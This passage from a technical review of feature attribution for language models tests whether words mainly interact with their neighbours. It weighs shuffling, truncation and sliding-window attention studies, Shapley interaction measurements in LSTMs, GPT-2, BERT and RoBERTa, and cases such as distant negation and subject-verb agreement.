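recovery(n) = [accuracy(n) − accuracy with all words shuffled] / [accuracy with only sentences shuffled − accuracy with all words shuffled]

The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the eight model pairings, D and H. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and MATH-Hard has difficult mathematics problems with open-ended answers.

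| Rationale | MMLU-Pro, D | MATH-Hard, D | MATH-Hard, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 | 36.8 | 28.3 |
| 3-word blocks | 78.3 | 57.3 | 43.7 |
| 5-word blocks | 81.3 | 65.7 | 58.0 |
| 8-word blocks | 83.1 | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| 20-word blocks | 83.8 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5 | 70.8 | 79.7 |
| Intact | 84.2 | 72.3 | 76.7 |

On MMLU-Pro, three-word blocks reach 78.3, recovering 63 per cent of the gap between 69.6 and 83.5. The order of the sentences hardly matters. Every pairing recovered at least half of the gap with two- or three-word blocks on MMLU-Pro, but half of the pairings needed five-word blocks to do so on MATH-Hard.

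Recovering half of a gap can still leave a large loss. On MATH-Hard, Pairing H recovers 58 per cent of the gap with five-word blocks, but its accuracy is almost 22 points below the score with shuffled sentences. With 20-word blocks, it is still 6 points below that score.

Wang and Wei also copied one model's internal state from a run with three-word blocks into a run with all words shuffled. Copying in layers 4 to 12 restored most of the difference in how strongly the model favoured the right answer, and copying in later layers restored much less. The model seems to combine adjacent words early on.

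This is good evidence that short phrases carry much of a rationale's value, but rationales may tolerate shuffling better than most text. Accuracy fell almost steadily as Wang and Wei cut more from the end, so the useful evidence is spread through the text, and a model that loses one phrase can probably rely on another. When they shuffled the question instead, the model needed much larger blocks. Attribution methods usually explain inputs such as reviews and questions, which may be more like the question than the rationale. Shuffling the rationale also left the question intact, so the rationale's words could still interact with words in the question, however far apart they were.

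### Restoring scrambled sentences

If models expect related words to be close together, they should find it harder to restore a scrambled sentence when the scrambling moves those words apart. Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues tested this in *Language Re-generation* (2026), using small GPT-2 models that earlier researchers had trained from scratch on scrambled English. They trained each model further on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original sentences, using three kinds of scrambling: reversing everything after a random point, shuffling tokens within groups of three, and shuffling the whole sentence.

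The "links" columns show, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the grammatical links match those of the original sentence. The short sentences come from speech and average 12 words; the long ones come from books and average 47.

| Scrambling | Links before repair, short | Links after repair, short | Links after repair, long | Exact repairs, short | Exact repairs, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the end | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 29% | 52% |
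| Shuffle groups of three | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 17% | 25% |
| Shuffle everything | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 23% | 1% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the more scrambling separates related words, the harder repair becomes. The links support this conclusion, and the collapse on long, fully shuffled sentences is striking. But the models exactly restored short sentences more often when they were fully shuffled than when they were locally shuffled.

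The ranking also depends on how the damage is measured. In the long sentences, reversal stretched the average grammatical link to 6.9 positions, compared with 3.6 for local shuffling, yet reversal was easier to undo.

A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that some reorderings leave more possible original sentences than others. A marker shows where the reversal starts, so a reversed sentence has only one possible original. A 12-token sentence shuffled in groups of three has up to 6⁴ = 1,296, and a fully shuffled one has up to 12!, or about 479 million. Full shuffling becomes much more ambiguous as sentences get longer. The experiment cannot easily separate a preference for nearby words from the difficulty of choosing among so many possible originals.

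After the models repaired locally shuffled short sentences, links in their output averaged 2.28 positions, compared with 2.49 in the originals. This is a direct sign of a preference for shorter links, but it concerns the sentences a small model writes, while attribution is about how a model combines the words it reads.

### Which predictions need distant text

Most predictions seem to need little context. Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* that text more than 2,000 tokens back improved only a small set of predictions, such as words the model could copy from that text.

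In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters increasingly long stretches of the most recent text until the model confidently predicted the actual next token. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80 per cent of cases.

This counts only cases that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text, so it may leave out many harder ones. The shortest stretch tested was 32 tokens, much wider than the one or two words on each side that L-Shapley often uses. When Vakilian and colleagues instead required the probabilities of all possible next tokens to stay close to their full-context values, the models needed more text, and under the stricter of two thresholds many predictions needed nearly all of the context.

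By contrast, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context, starting from 2,000 tokens, improved the prediction of more than 40 per cent of tokens in almost all settings. It always improved more predictions than it worsened. The 40 per cent figure includes improvements of any size, so distant text could plausibly help many predictions slightly and a few greatly.

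Averaging over all tokens can hide large effects on a few of them. If removing distant text lowers the log probability of one token in a hundred by 3 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss rises by only 0.03 and perplexity by about 3 per cent, even though the affected tokens have become 20 times less likely. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of perplexity and proposes separately measuring the tokens that depend on distant text.

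*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to track how models improve with training on long texts. A reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full text and once from a local chunk of about 4,000 tokens. A token counts as depending on distant text if its loss is below 2 with the full text and more than 2 higher with the chunk. This means the token's probability is above 0.135 with the full text and at least 7.4 times as high as with the chunk.

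A low average loss gives little reassurance about predictions that depend on something far back in a document, and those may well be the ones people ask to have explained.

### Models that mostly attend within a window

Many recent models have a form of locality built in. An attention layer updates each token's internal representation with information from other tokens' representations. A global layer lets a token draw on all earlier tokens, and the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. A sliding-window layer restricts the token to the most recent w tokens, so computation grows only in proportion to length, as *LoGo* (2026) explains.

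The reports on *Olmo 3* (2025), *ZGCM-1* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describe a mixture of local and global layers. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives four local layers for every global one in the smallest model and five in the others. *AnchorCredit* (2026) lists the layers of Gemma 4 E4B, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists those of the older Gemma 3 4B.

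| Model | Window, in tokens | Sliding-window layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,024 | 5 for each global layer |
| Olmo 3 | 4,096 | 3 of every 4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 512 | 35 of 42 |
| ZGCM-1 | 128 | 27 of 32 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2,048 | 3 of every 4 |

Distant information can still reach a token because layers pass it along, as *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) describes. With a window of w tokens that includes the current one, a single layer reaches back w − 1 tokens, and L layers reach back L × (w − 1). The five local layers at the start of ZGCM-1 therefore reach back 5 × 127 = 635 tokens. Information from a word 300 tokens back can reach the current token in three layers, through two tokens in between. The sixth layer is global and gives every token direct access to all earlier ones, whose representations by then include information about their surroundings.

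The windows cause delays. If a layer computes something new about a token just outside the window, that information may not arrive until the next local relay or global layer. In a model with three local layers for each global one, *Post-Boundary Bridge* reports a maximum delay of four layers.

This design shows that a model can work well when most of its attention is limited to a window. It does not show that distant words are dispensable, because the developers chose windows largely to save computation and memory, and they kept some global layers to carry long-range information. The windows are also far too wide for us to learn much from them about neighbourhoods of a few words. Even the 128-token window in ZGCM-1 is several times longer than most of the film-review sentences in SST-2.

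### Using distant words without combining them

Truncation measures how much distant text helps while the nearby words stay in place. A neighbours-only method depends instead on whether distant text changes the contribution of the word being scored.

Suppose the log probability of a prediction is −1 with the full text and −3 without the distant part, and that masking one nearby word changes these figures to −2 and −4. Removing the distant text lowers the log probability by 2 in both cases, so truncation makes the prediction much less likely. But the nearby word adds 1 with or without the distant text, so the two do not interact, and ignoring the distant text still gives the nearby word the right score.

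Truncation can also miss a strong interaction. In the earlier example, "terrible" and "awful" have an interaction of −0.35. If "awful" is far away, removing it only lowers the probability of a negative review from 0.95 to 0.9, because "terrible" is still there. Long texts often repeat themselves, so recent text can be enough for a prediction even when recent and distant words interact strongly.

Shuffling is also an unreliable test of whether words interact. If a model gave each word a score that depends on its position and added up the scores, shuffling would change its output even though no two words interact. If a model responded only when "not" and "good" both appeared anywhere in a text, shuffling would leave its output unchanged despite the strong interaction between the two words.

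Truncation would be much more informative if researchers ran it twice, once with a given nearby word present and once with it masked. The difference between truncation's effects on the loss in the two cases is the interaction between that word and all the distant text. This amounts to the four-run check on L-Shapley described earlier.

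## Direct measurements of interaction between words

Measuring the interaction between many pairs of words at different distances in a trained model tests the locality assumption more directly than truncation or shuffling, which show how a model uses whole stretches of text. Published measurements for an LSTM, GPT-2 and BERT all show that the average interaction falls as the words get farther apart. This supports the claim that interaction decays with distance in small models and short sentences. It is weaker support for leaving distant words out of a computation, because the fall looks gradual and an average does not show how far a given word is from the word it interacts with most strongly.

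### Interdependence in an LSTM

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, built their measure on contextual decomposition, the phrase-scoring method described earlier. Let h(A) be the part of the LSTM's internal state that comes from word A, h(B) the part from word B, and h(A, B) the part from the two words together. The interdependence of A and B is

DI(A, B) = ‖h(A, B) − h(A) − h(B)‖ / ‖h(A, B)‖

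The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 0 means the two words contribute separately. Saphra and Lopez expect a high score for the words in "piece of cake" when it means an easy task, and a lower one for "slice of cake", whose meaning follows from its parts.

They trained a one-layer LSTM on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the interdependence of word pairs in English sentences annotated with dependency trees. Average interdependence fell with positional distance. Among pairs the same number of positions apart, it also broadly fell with syntactic distance, more clearly when the words were farther apart. This second pattern held both for word classes that readily gain new members, such as nouns, and for closed classes, such as determiners. Positional distance alone therefore doesn't fully account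 for interdependence, even in an LSTM, which reads words in order and has no grammar built in.

The measure has two weaknesses. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that words outside the pair can still affect the part of the state that the method assigns to the pair, the same problem that led Jin and colleagues to average over contexts. They also took each score when the LSTM read the later word. In a distant pair, the LSTM had read the earlier word many steps before, so some of the fall in scores with distance may simply reflect the LSTM losing information about that word.

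Saphra and Lopez also trained LSTMs on artificial sequences in which an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol after an intervening span, much as "either" predicts "or". The networks learned this link faster when they already knew the span from elsewhere in the data. But they then predicted the closing symbol poorly after unfamiliar spans, and the opening symbol had become highly interdependent with the span. In such a network, the link between two distant words partly depends on the words between them. A rule that groups "either" and "or" with all the words between them would describe this fairly well, but a rule that groups each word only with the two words on each side of it would not.

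### How the score works for GPT-2 and BERT

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, made similar measurements on two transformers. This is the final version of the 2024 study mentioned earlier, and some of its results are different. For two tokens A and B, the score is

interaction = ‖p(nothing masked) − p(A masked) − p(B masked) + p(both masked)‖ / ‖p(nothing masked)‖

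Here p is the list of probabilities the model gives to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 predicts the next token, and BERT predicts a masked one.

In an invented example, a model with a vocabulary of two tokens gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 with nothing masked, 0.5 and 0.5 with A masked, 0.6 and 0.4 with B masked, and 0.5 and 0.5 with both masked. The four-term difference is +0.2 for the first token and −0.2 for the second, a vector of length 0.28. Dividing by 0.82, the length of the unmasked output, gives a score of 0.34.

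The published definition doesn't fully specify what happens to the rest of the sentence. The paper describes each of the four terms as a Shapley value, estimated by adding tokens in random orders, which would average over many partly masked sentences. But the Shapley value of an empty set is always zero, so the score would divide by zero. The formula makes sense if each term is instead the model's output with the named tokens masked, in which case the other tokens could be either left in place or averaged over.

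The measured interaction between two words can depend heavily on whether the other words are masked. Suppose a model's score is 1 if the text contains both "not" and "good" or both "never" and "enjoyable", and 0 otherwise. In a text with all four words, masking "not", "good" or both changes nothing, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. With the other two words masked, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. An interaction score computed with the rest of the text in place can therefore miss an interaction when another pair in the text has the same effect, and so can a distance curve built from such scores.

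### The distance curves

Singhvi and colleagues used WikiText-2 sentences cut to 20 tokens; the 2024 version had allowed 50. For each pair of tokens, they recorded the number of positions between the two and the number of positions from the predicted token to the nearer one. In both models, average interaction fell at every step as either distance rose from 1 to 6.

Interaction seems to fall moderately with distance between tokens. The scale of the published graph suggests averages between about 0.6 and 0.5 for GPT-2, and between just under 0.3 and just over 0.2 for BERT. If GPT-2's average falls evenly from 0.62 at one position to 0.48 at six, 63 per cent of a word's total interaction within six positions is with words three to six positions away. L-Shapley with two neighbours on each side ignores all of these interactions.

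The true share may be smaller. Because the score cannot be negative, sampling error raises it at every distance and makes weak interactions look stronger than they are. Interactions of opposite sign could also cancel in a word's Shapley value. Still, this curve gives little reason to stop at two words, and it does not cover words more than six positions apart.

Singhvi and colleagues report that interaction between words falls dramatically with distance from the predicted token. They conclude that the models treat distant context more like an unordered collection of words, which agrees with what Khandelwal and colleagues found by shuffling. This suggests a different form of locality for explaining next-token predictions, based on how far words are from the prediction. Two adjacent words may interact strongly for the token that follows them and hardly at all for a token ten positions later.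 It might then be better to use model runs to test combinations of words near the prediction than combinations of each word with its neighbours.

This second result does not apply to the sentiment classifiers that HEDGE and L-Shapley explain. A classifier gives one label to the whole text, so there is no predicted position that a pair of words could be near.

### Syntax and idioms at a fixed distance

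Words that are close in a dependency tree are usually also close in the text. To separate the two kinds of distance, Singhvi and colleagues grouped token pairs that had the same distance between the tokens and the same distance to the prediction. Within each group, they calculated the rank correlation between syntactic distance and interaction. A negative correlation means that syntactically closer pairs interact more.

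| Model | Groups with a significant correlation | Negative | Positive | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 15 | 0 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| BERT | 10 | 5 | 5 | −0.09 to +0.04 |

A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ranks, so the relationship in GPT-2 seems weak, although the paper calls it strong. The sign is consistent, so GPT-2 probably combines syntactically close words somewhat more, but syntactic distance is a poor predictor of how strongly a particular pair interacts.

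Earlier versions of the study reached the opposite conclusion about which model relies on syntax. The 2023 workshop abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, associates syntax with masked models such as BERT and position with models that predict the next token, as does the 2024 version. The final paper does not explain the reversal. The shorter sentences may have contributed, and so may the final study's choice to give tokens from the same word a syntactic distance of zero. An appendix to the 2024 version reports that such tokens interact less than adjacent tokens usually do, at least in a multilingual masked model, perhaps because each is easy to guess from the rest. These pairs would raise the correlation, mainly among adjacent tokens.

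In GPT-2, interaction falls with positional distance in all the versions, so this is the safer finding. The syntactic results are too small and too inconsistent to justify defining a word's neighbours by the dependency tree instead of by position. They also cover only pairs up to four positions apart, where positional and syntactic distance can't differ much. In the earlier example about the dull film, "film" and "dull" are eight positions apart but only one link apart in the dependency tree. Testing pairs like that would be much more informative.

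Singhvi and colleagues found a clearer result for multiword expressions, phrases that work as a unit, which they identified with an automatic tagger. The tagger separates strong expressions, such as "close call", from weak ones, such as "near miss", in which each word keeps its ordinary meaning. At the same distance, tokens in one expression interacted more than the average pair in both models, and tokens in strong expressions interacted more than tokens in weak ones. The words of weak expressions also tend to occur together, so frequent co-occurrence cannot explain the whole effect, and the models seem to combine words more when the meaning of the phrase requires it.

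The versions also disagree about which type of model shows this effect more strongly. The effect matters for attribution because two tokens three or four positions apart can interact far more than the average at that distance if they belong to the same idiom. Most idioms are short, so a neighbourhood of five words would usually contain them, but a neighbourhood of one or two words would split some of them.

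### Testing interaction scores against known rules

All of these curves rest on the assumption that the score measures what the model does. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested this assumption on models whose rules they knew. They trained small networks to separate valid strings of an artificial language from slightly corrupted ones until the networks made no errors on training or test strings. A network can do this only by using the language's rules, so a good interaction method should give high scores to the symbols that the rules connect.

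They measured the average relative rank of the correct partner. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with the other symbols from weakest (0) to strongest (1) and noted the correct partner's rank. A perfect method averages 1, and random scores average about 0.5.

In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols match, regardless of what follows. Strings had up to 20 symbols. The Shapley-Taylor index, the type of score Singhvi and colleagues use, reached 0.83 when a vector of zeros replaced the missing symbols and 1.00 when the replacements came from other valid strings.

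The harder language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. In "([])", the outer brackets belong together although they are three positions apart. Jumelet and Zuidema generated 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets and made invalid ones by changing a single bracket. The table gives the results for four methods on an LSTM. Group ablation masks two symbols together and measures how much the output falls. The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index average the four-term difference over coalitions, with different weights. Integrated Hessians uses derivatives instead.

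| Method | Zeros | Same bracket in the other style | Drawn by overall frequency | Drawn to fit the remaining brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | – |

When the replacements are zeros, the Shapley-Taylor index does little better than chance, even though the network must be matching brackets to classify the strings without error. The same index is almost perfect when the replacements fit the rest of the string. The choice of replacement matters far more here than the choice between the two Shapley-based indices.

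This is a serious problem for any distance curve measured with padding or another fixed neutral token. If the score can miss a partner that the model certainly uses, a low average at some distance may mean either that the model does not combine words at that distance or that its output on the masked text is erratic. The bracket scores pool near and far partners, so they do not show whether the error makes a curve too steep or too flat.

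Jumelet and Zuidema then studied RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they had trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used sentences of at most 14 tokens, short enough to compute the Shapley-based indices exactly. No one knows the true rules this model follows, so they ranked the other words in each sentence by how strongly they interacted with a given word, and checked how high that word's parent (the word it depends on in the dependency tree) came.

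| Method | Zeros | Padding token | Drawn by word frequency | Drawn jointly from a corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

Zeros and padding now give the best scores, although they did badly or were not tested on brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that zeros are a more neutral input for RoBERTa. They also warn that results on small artificial tasks may not predict how well a method works on real language. A researcher measuring a distance curve therefore cannot rely on the replacement that worked best on brackets, and has no certain way to check the choice on English.

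The RoBERTa scores may also reflect closeness more than grammar. Futrell and colleagues found that linked words in 12-word English sentences are 1.9 positions apart on average. Ranking the other words by nearness alone would therefore give the parent an average relative rank of at least about 0.77, and no method in the table does better. The comparison is rough because the sentences and annotation differ, but it means that a score based only on nearness could match these results.

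Agreement with the dependency tree also got worse in longer sentences. For group ablation with padding, the correlation between sentence length and average relative rank was −0.38. Jumelet and Zuidema find this unsurprising, since a longer sentence has more words that could outrank the parent. But random scores would give an average relative rank of about 0.5 at any length, so the measure itself does not cause the decline. If the decline continues beyond 14 tokens, interaction scores would be least reliable in the long texts where the locality assumption saves the most computation.

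### Falling averages and the strongest partner

A curve that falls with distance does not establish that each word's strongest partner is nearby. For example, a word in the middle of every 20-word sentence might have an interaction of 0.3 with each of its two neighbours, 1.0 with one other word, whose position varies from sentence to sentence, and 0.05 with the remaining 16. Averaged over many sentences, the interaction would be 0.30 for adjacent words and about 0.11 for all others, even though the strongest partner is never adjacent.

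Even if a word has no special distant partner, its strongest interaction may be with a distant word, because more words are far away than close by. Suppose individual interactions vary widely around the evenly falling GPT-2 averages given earlier, following an exponential distribution. Within six positions, a word has four partners at distance one or two and eight at distances three to six. The strongest of the twelve would be more than two positions away in nearly 60 per cent of cases. The spread in this example is invented, but it shows that we can learn little from averages alone about how far away a word's strongest partner is.

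The locality assumption needs the stronger statement, or something close to it, because an attribution method explains one text at a time.

Checking the stronger statement would take little compute. Scoring every pair of tokens in a 20-token sentence, with the rest of the sentence left in place, takes 211 runs: one on the intact text, 20 with one token masked and 190 with two masked. At a thousand runs a second, a thousand sentences would take less than four minutes. One could then report how often a word's strongest partner lies within one, two or five positions. An average curve is computed from the same pair scores, so anyone who has measured one could probably produce this figure.

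### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a curve showing how interaction between two words varies with the distance between them for a language model released in 2025 or 2026. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and BERT from 2018, and Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to models of the size now in commercial use.

Several recent papers measure interactions in larger models for other purposes. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) calculate how much the presence of one token changes the attribution of another. The effect can differ in the two directions. In one prompt to Google's Gemma 3, the presence of "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", but the presence of "pulmonary" lowered that of "embolism". Their method also picked out "honey" with "butter" and "chest" with "ct".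 These pairs fit the assumption that interactions are mostly local, but Baniecki and colleagues call their language experiments a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes masking every combination of a prompt's words to find groups that act together, such as "green hand" in the sense of a beginner. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) calculates interactions among ten randomly chosen words in each of 100 sentences. The resulting 4,500 pairs would be enough to plot roughly how interaction strength changes with distance. However, the sampling leaves out stop words, and many stop-word lists include "not". For longer texts, search methods such as SPEX could look for strong interactions at any distance.

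*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) used gradients to measure a simpler quantity, how much a prediction depends on earlier text. It found that this dependence falls as a power law of distance, with an exponent of about one half to two thirds. Between a fifth and a third of the dependence is on text more than 512 tokens back, and the decline was slower in larger models. If interaction, which is a different quantity, follows a similar pattern, curves from GPT-2 would understate how far it reaches in current models.

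*End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (Sheriff, 2026) shows how far an average can be from the more extreme cases. Sheriff studied MDLM, a model that writes text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time. For a masked token, he replaced all visible text more than d positions away with text from an unrelated document, then measured how much of the model's probability moved to different tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1.

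Over the distances tested, up to 64 tokens, the average effect fell roughly exponentially with distance d, and an exponential fitted slightly better than a power law. The largest effects shrank less. In the most affected 5 per cent of cases, at least 0.999 of the probability moved when d was 1, and at least 0.72 when d was 64. Unrelated text can mislead a model more than masking would, and in some trials only a quarter of the tokens were visible, so the model had little nearby text to rely on. Both would inflate these figures. Even so, the average effect can fall smoothly with distance while distant text still strongly affects about one prediction in twenty.

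## Negation, coreference and other links between distant words

An average over all pairs of words cannot identify which distant words a model needs, but grammar can suggest candidates. A negation can reverse the meaning of a word at the far end of its sentence, a verb agrees with a subject that may be several nouns back, and a pronoun can refer to a name in an earlier sentence. Such difficult cases are a minority in ordinary text, but an attribution method with a narrow window can give misleading explanations of them.

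### How far a negation reaches

A negation's cue is the word that expresses it, such as "not" or "never", and its scope is the part of the sentence it negates. In "not a bad", which HEDGE picked out as a phrase, the cue is two positions from the word it reverses, so even a narrow window includes both. In "I don't think the film, for all its charm, is good", "don't" is nine positions from "good".

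With two neighbours on each side, L-Shapley would test "good" only alongside "charm" and "is", and would probably score it as praise. It would test "don't" only alongside "I", "think" and "the", which have no sentiment to reverse. The explanation of a negative prediction would then consist mainly of two positive words. Under the contiguity rule, any group containing both "don't" and "good" would also have to contain the eight words between them, including "charm", which the writer does not deny.

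Negation is common. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (Sineva, Grünewald and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that 9 to 32 per cent of sentences contain negation, depending on the English corpus. *Resolving Legalese* (Christen, Shaitarova and colleagues, 2023) marks negation cues and scopes in court decisions and compares them with older collections. The last column below is the product of the two before it, so it is only a rough estimate of scope length.

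| Collection | Sentences with a negation | Tokens per sentence | Share of tokens in scope | Approximate scope, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFU (English reviews) | 20% | 24.5 | 22% | 5 |
| BioScope (English biomedical texts) | 14% | 28.5 | 26% | 7 |
| ConanDoyle-neg (English fiction) | 25% | 22.1 | 32% | 7 |
| Swiss court decisions in German | 54% | 27.7 | 36% | 10 |
| Swiss court decisions in Italian | 42% | 40.8 | 30% | 12 |
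| German court decisions | 41% | 31.1 | 50% | 16 |
| Swiss court decisions in French | 36% | 48.5 | 38% | 18 |

The court figures overstate how common negation is, because Christen and colleagues selected documents with many negation words. The scope lengths are more useful here. Two words on each side of a cue can cover at most about four sevenths of an average scope in the fiction and a quarter of one in the German court decisions. Even five words on each side can cover at most about two thirds of an average scope in the court decisions.

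However, a word can be in a negation cue's scope without affecting the prediction. A scope of sixteen words may contain only one that does, and that word may be next to the cue. Scope length also depends on the annotation rules. ConanDoyle-neg includes the subject in the scope and BioScope does not, while the court guidelines include subordinate clauses. Morante and Daelemans report in *ConanDoyle-neg* that their two annotators agreed less about scopes (F-scores of 85 and 77 out of 100) than about cues (95 and 93).

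Sineva and colleagues tested a simple local rule that treats everything from the negation cue to the next punctuation mark as the scope. In the fiction, the rule recovered 62 per cent of the scope tokens, but its F-score for matching the exact scope was only 9.9, compared with 45.9 on the reviews and 43.2 on the biomedical abstracts. Much of what it misses in the fiction probably comes before the cue. Under the guidelines for the fiction, the negation in "Mary came to the lecture with no books" covers the whole sentence, including "Mary", six positions before "no".

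For negation, the claim that interacting words form an unbroken span holds up better than the claim that words interact only with their neighbours. According to de Jong (2021), in *Scope resolution of predicted negation cues*, every scope in BioScope is an unbroken span, as in "no effect on IL-10 secretion". ConanDoyle-neg allows broken scopes, but often only the cue breaks them. In "I don't know what made me look up", an example from CLiPS, a research group in Antwerp, the scope lies on both sides of "n't", but the cue and scope together are unbroken. "Neither Mary nor Sam like pizza" is harder for the unbroken-span claim, because Sineva and colleagues read it as two negations, and the one about Mary skips over "nor Sam".

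### Whether sentiment tests would reveal the problem

HEDGE and several related methods were tested largely on film reviews, especially the single sentences of SST-2. No one seems to have counted the distant negations in SST-2. The best available substitute may be the SFU reviews, where about one in five sentences contains a negation, usually with a short scope.

Suppose that the word the cue reverses lies outside the window in one in ten of those negated sentences. This figure is invented, but at that rate the problem would affect 2 per cent of all sentences. If a method's AOPC fell by 0.5 on each of them, its average would fall by only 0.01. On SST-2, HEDGE beat Shapley sampling by 0.007 to 0.017, so a complete failure on distant negation would change the average by no more than the ordinary differences between methods.

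Distant negations are probably rare in single sentences, but a whole review has more chances to contain one. An average IMDB review of 325.6 words would contain about 13 sentences of the SFU length. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a distant negation, 23 per cent of reviews would contain at least one. Many of these might not matter, since a long review usually has plenty of other evidence. But negation corpora mark scopes only within sentences, so they would not count the reversal in "Everyone says this film is good. I disagree."

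Another reply is that larger units shorten the distance. If a method splits the example sentence at its commas, the units are "I don't think the film", "for all its charm" and "is good", and a neighbourhood of two units on each side includes both "don't" and "good". But if the method also separates "I don't think" from "the film", the two words are three units apart and the neighbourhood no longer includes both. Whether larger units help therefore depends on where the method splits the sentence.

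Syntactic distance works better for this sentence. In Universal Dependencies, both "n't" and "good" attach to "think", so they are two links apart. A neighbourhood of two links would include both words no matter how long the aside about charm was.

All of this assumes that the model connects the distant words. Christen and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on negation in other kinds of text identified negation scopes in the court decisions with a token F-score of at most 71.6. Including court decisions in the training raised this to as much as 91.1. If a classifier doesn't connect "don't" with "good", there is no interaction to find, and an explanation that presents "good" as praise correctly describes the model's mistake.

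### Subjects and verbs with other nouns between them

In "The boys near the car greet", the verb agrees with "boys", four positions back, not with "car", the noun just before it. Researchers call a noun like "car", whose number differs from the subject's, an attractor. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues made agreement a widely used test of language models by checking whether a model gives a higher probability to the verb form that matches the subject.

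Difficult cases are uncommon in newspaper text. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, searched 49,168 sentences of the Penn Treebank for verbs that show number, have an attractor somewhere before them and do not directly follow their subject. They then removed cases where every attractor came more than ten words before the subject. This left 1,448 cases, about three per hundred sentences. Some of these attractors precede the subject, so cases like "The boys near the car" must be even rarer.

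Agreement also differs from negation because the verb is the word the model is predicting, not part of the input. L-Shapley can therefore give "boys" credit for the plural verb without looking at distant words. But it can miss the interaction between the two nouns, because "car" should matter less once the model has identified the real subject.

Suppose that a model's score is the log odds of "greet" over "greets", and that only "boys" and "car" affect it. The score is 0 with neither noun, +3 with "boys" alone, −2 with "car" alone and +2.5 with both. The interaction is then +1.5, and the Shapley value of "car" is −1.25. L-Shapley with two neighbours on each side gives "car" −2, because it masks "boys" whenever it scores "car". The negative sign is correct, since "car" favours the singular, but the effect is overstated by 60 per cent.

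Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, traced how an LSTM trained on Wikipedia handles such sentences. They adapted contextual decomposition, which leaves a phrase's interactions with other words out of its score. They added some of these interactions back because the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when the model should use that information. This interaction can span any number of words.

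They then made the model choose a verb using only the subject's contribution, or only the model's learned constants, which do not encode any particular word. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for sentences like the one about the boys.

| Subject, then nearer noun | Full model | Subject only | Constants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 |
| Singular, plural | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 |
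| Plural, singular | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Plural, plural | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 |

The model predicts a singular verb by default, and a plural one only when the subject provides evidence for it. Frequency alone does not explain this, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in its training text. Predictions in two sentences with the same grammar and the same distances can therefore depend on a distant word to very different degrees. An attribution method that ignored the subject would lose little when the subject is singular, but would miss the main reason for the prediction when it is plural.

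### Why explanations often point to the previous word

Explanations of next-word predictions can make a model seem to rely on nearby words more than it does, because a single prediction combines several decisions. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually assign the most credit to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking".

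A contrastive explanation changes only the value function, which now scores the difference between two possible outputs. When Yin and Neubig asked why GPT-2 predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the explanation highlighted "dog". When they compared "barking" with "walking", it highlighted "stop". Both words are further back than "from".

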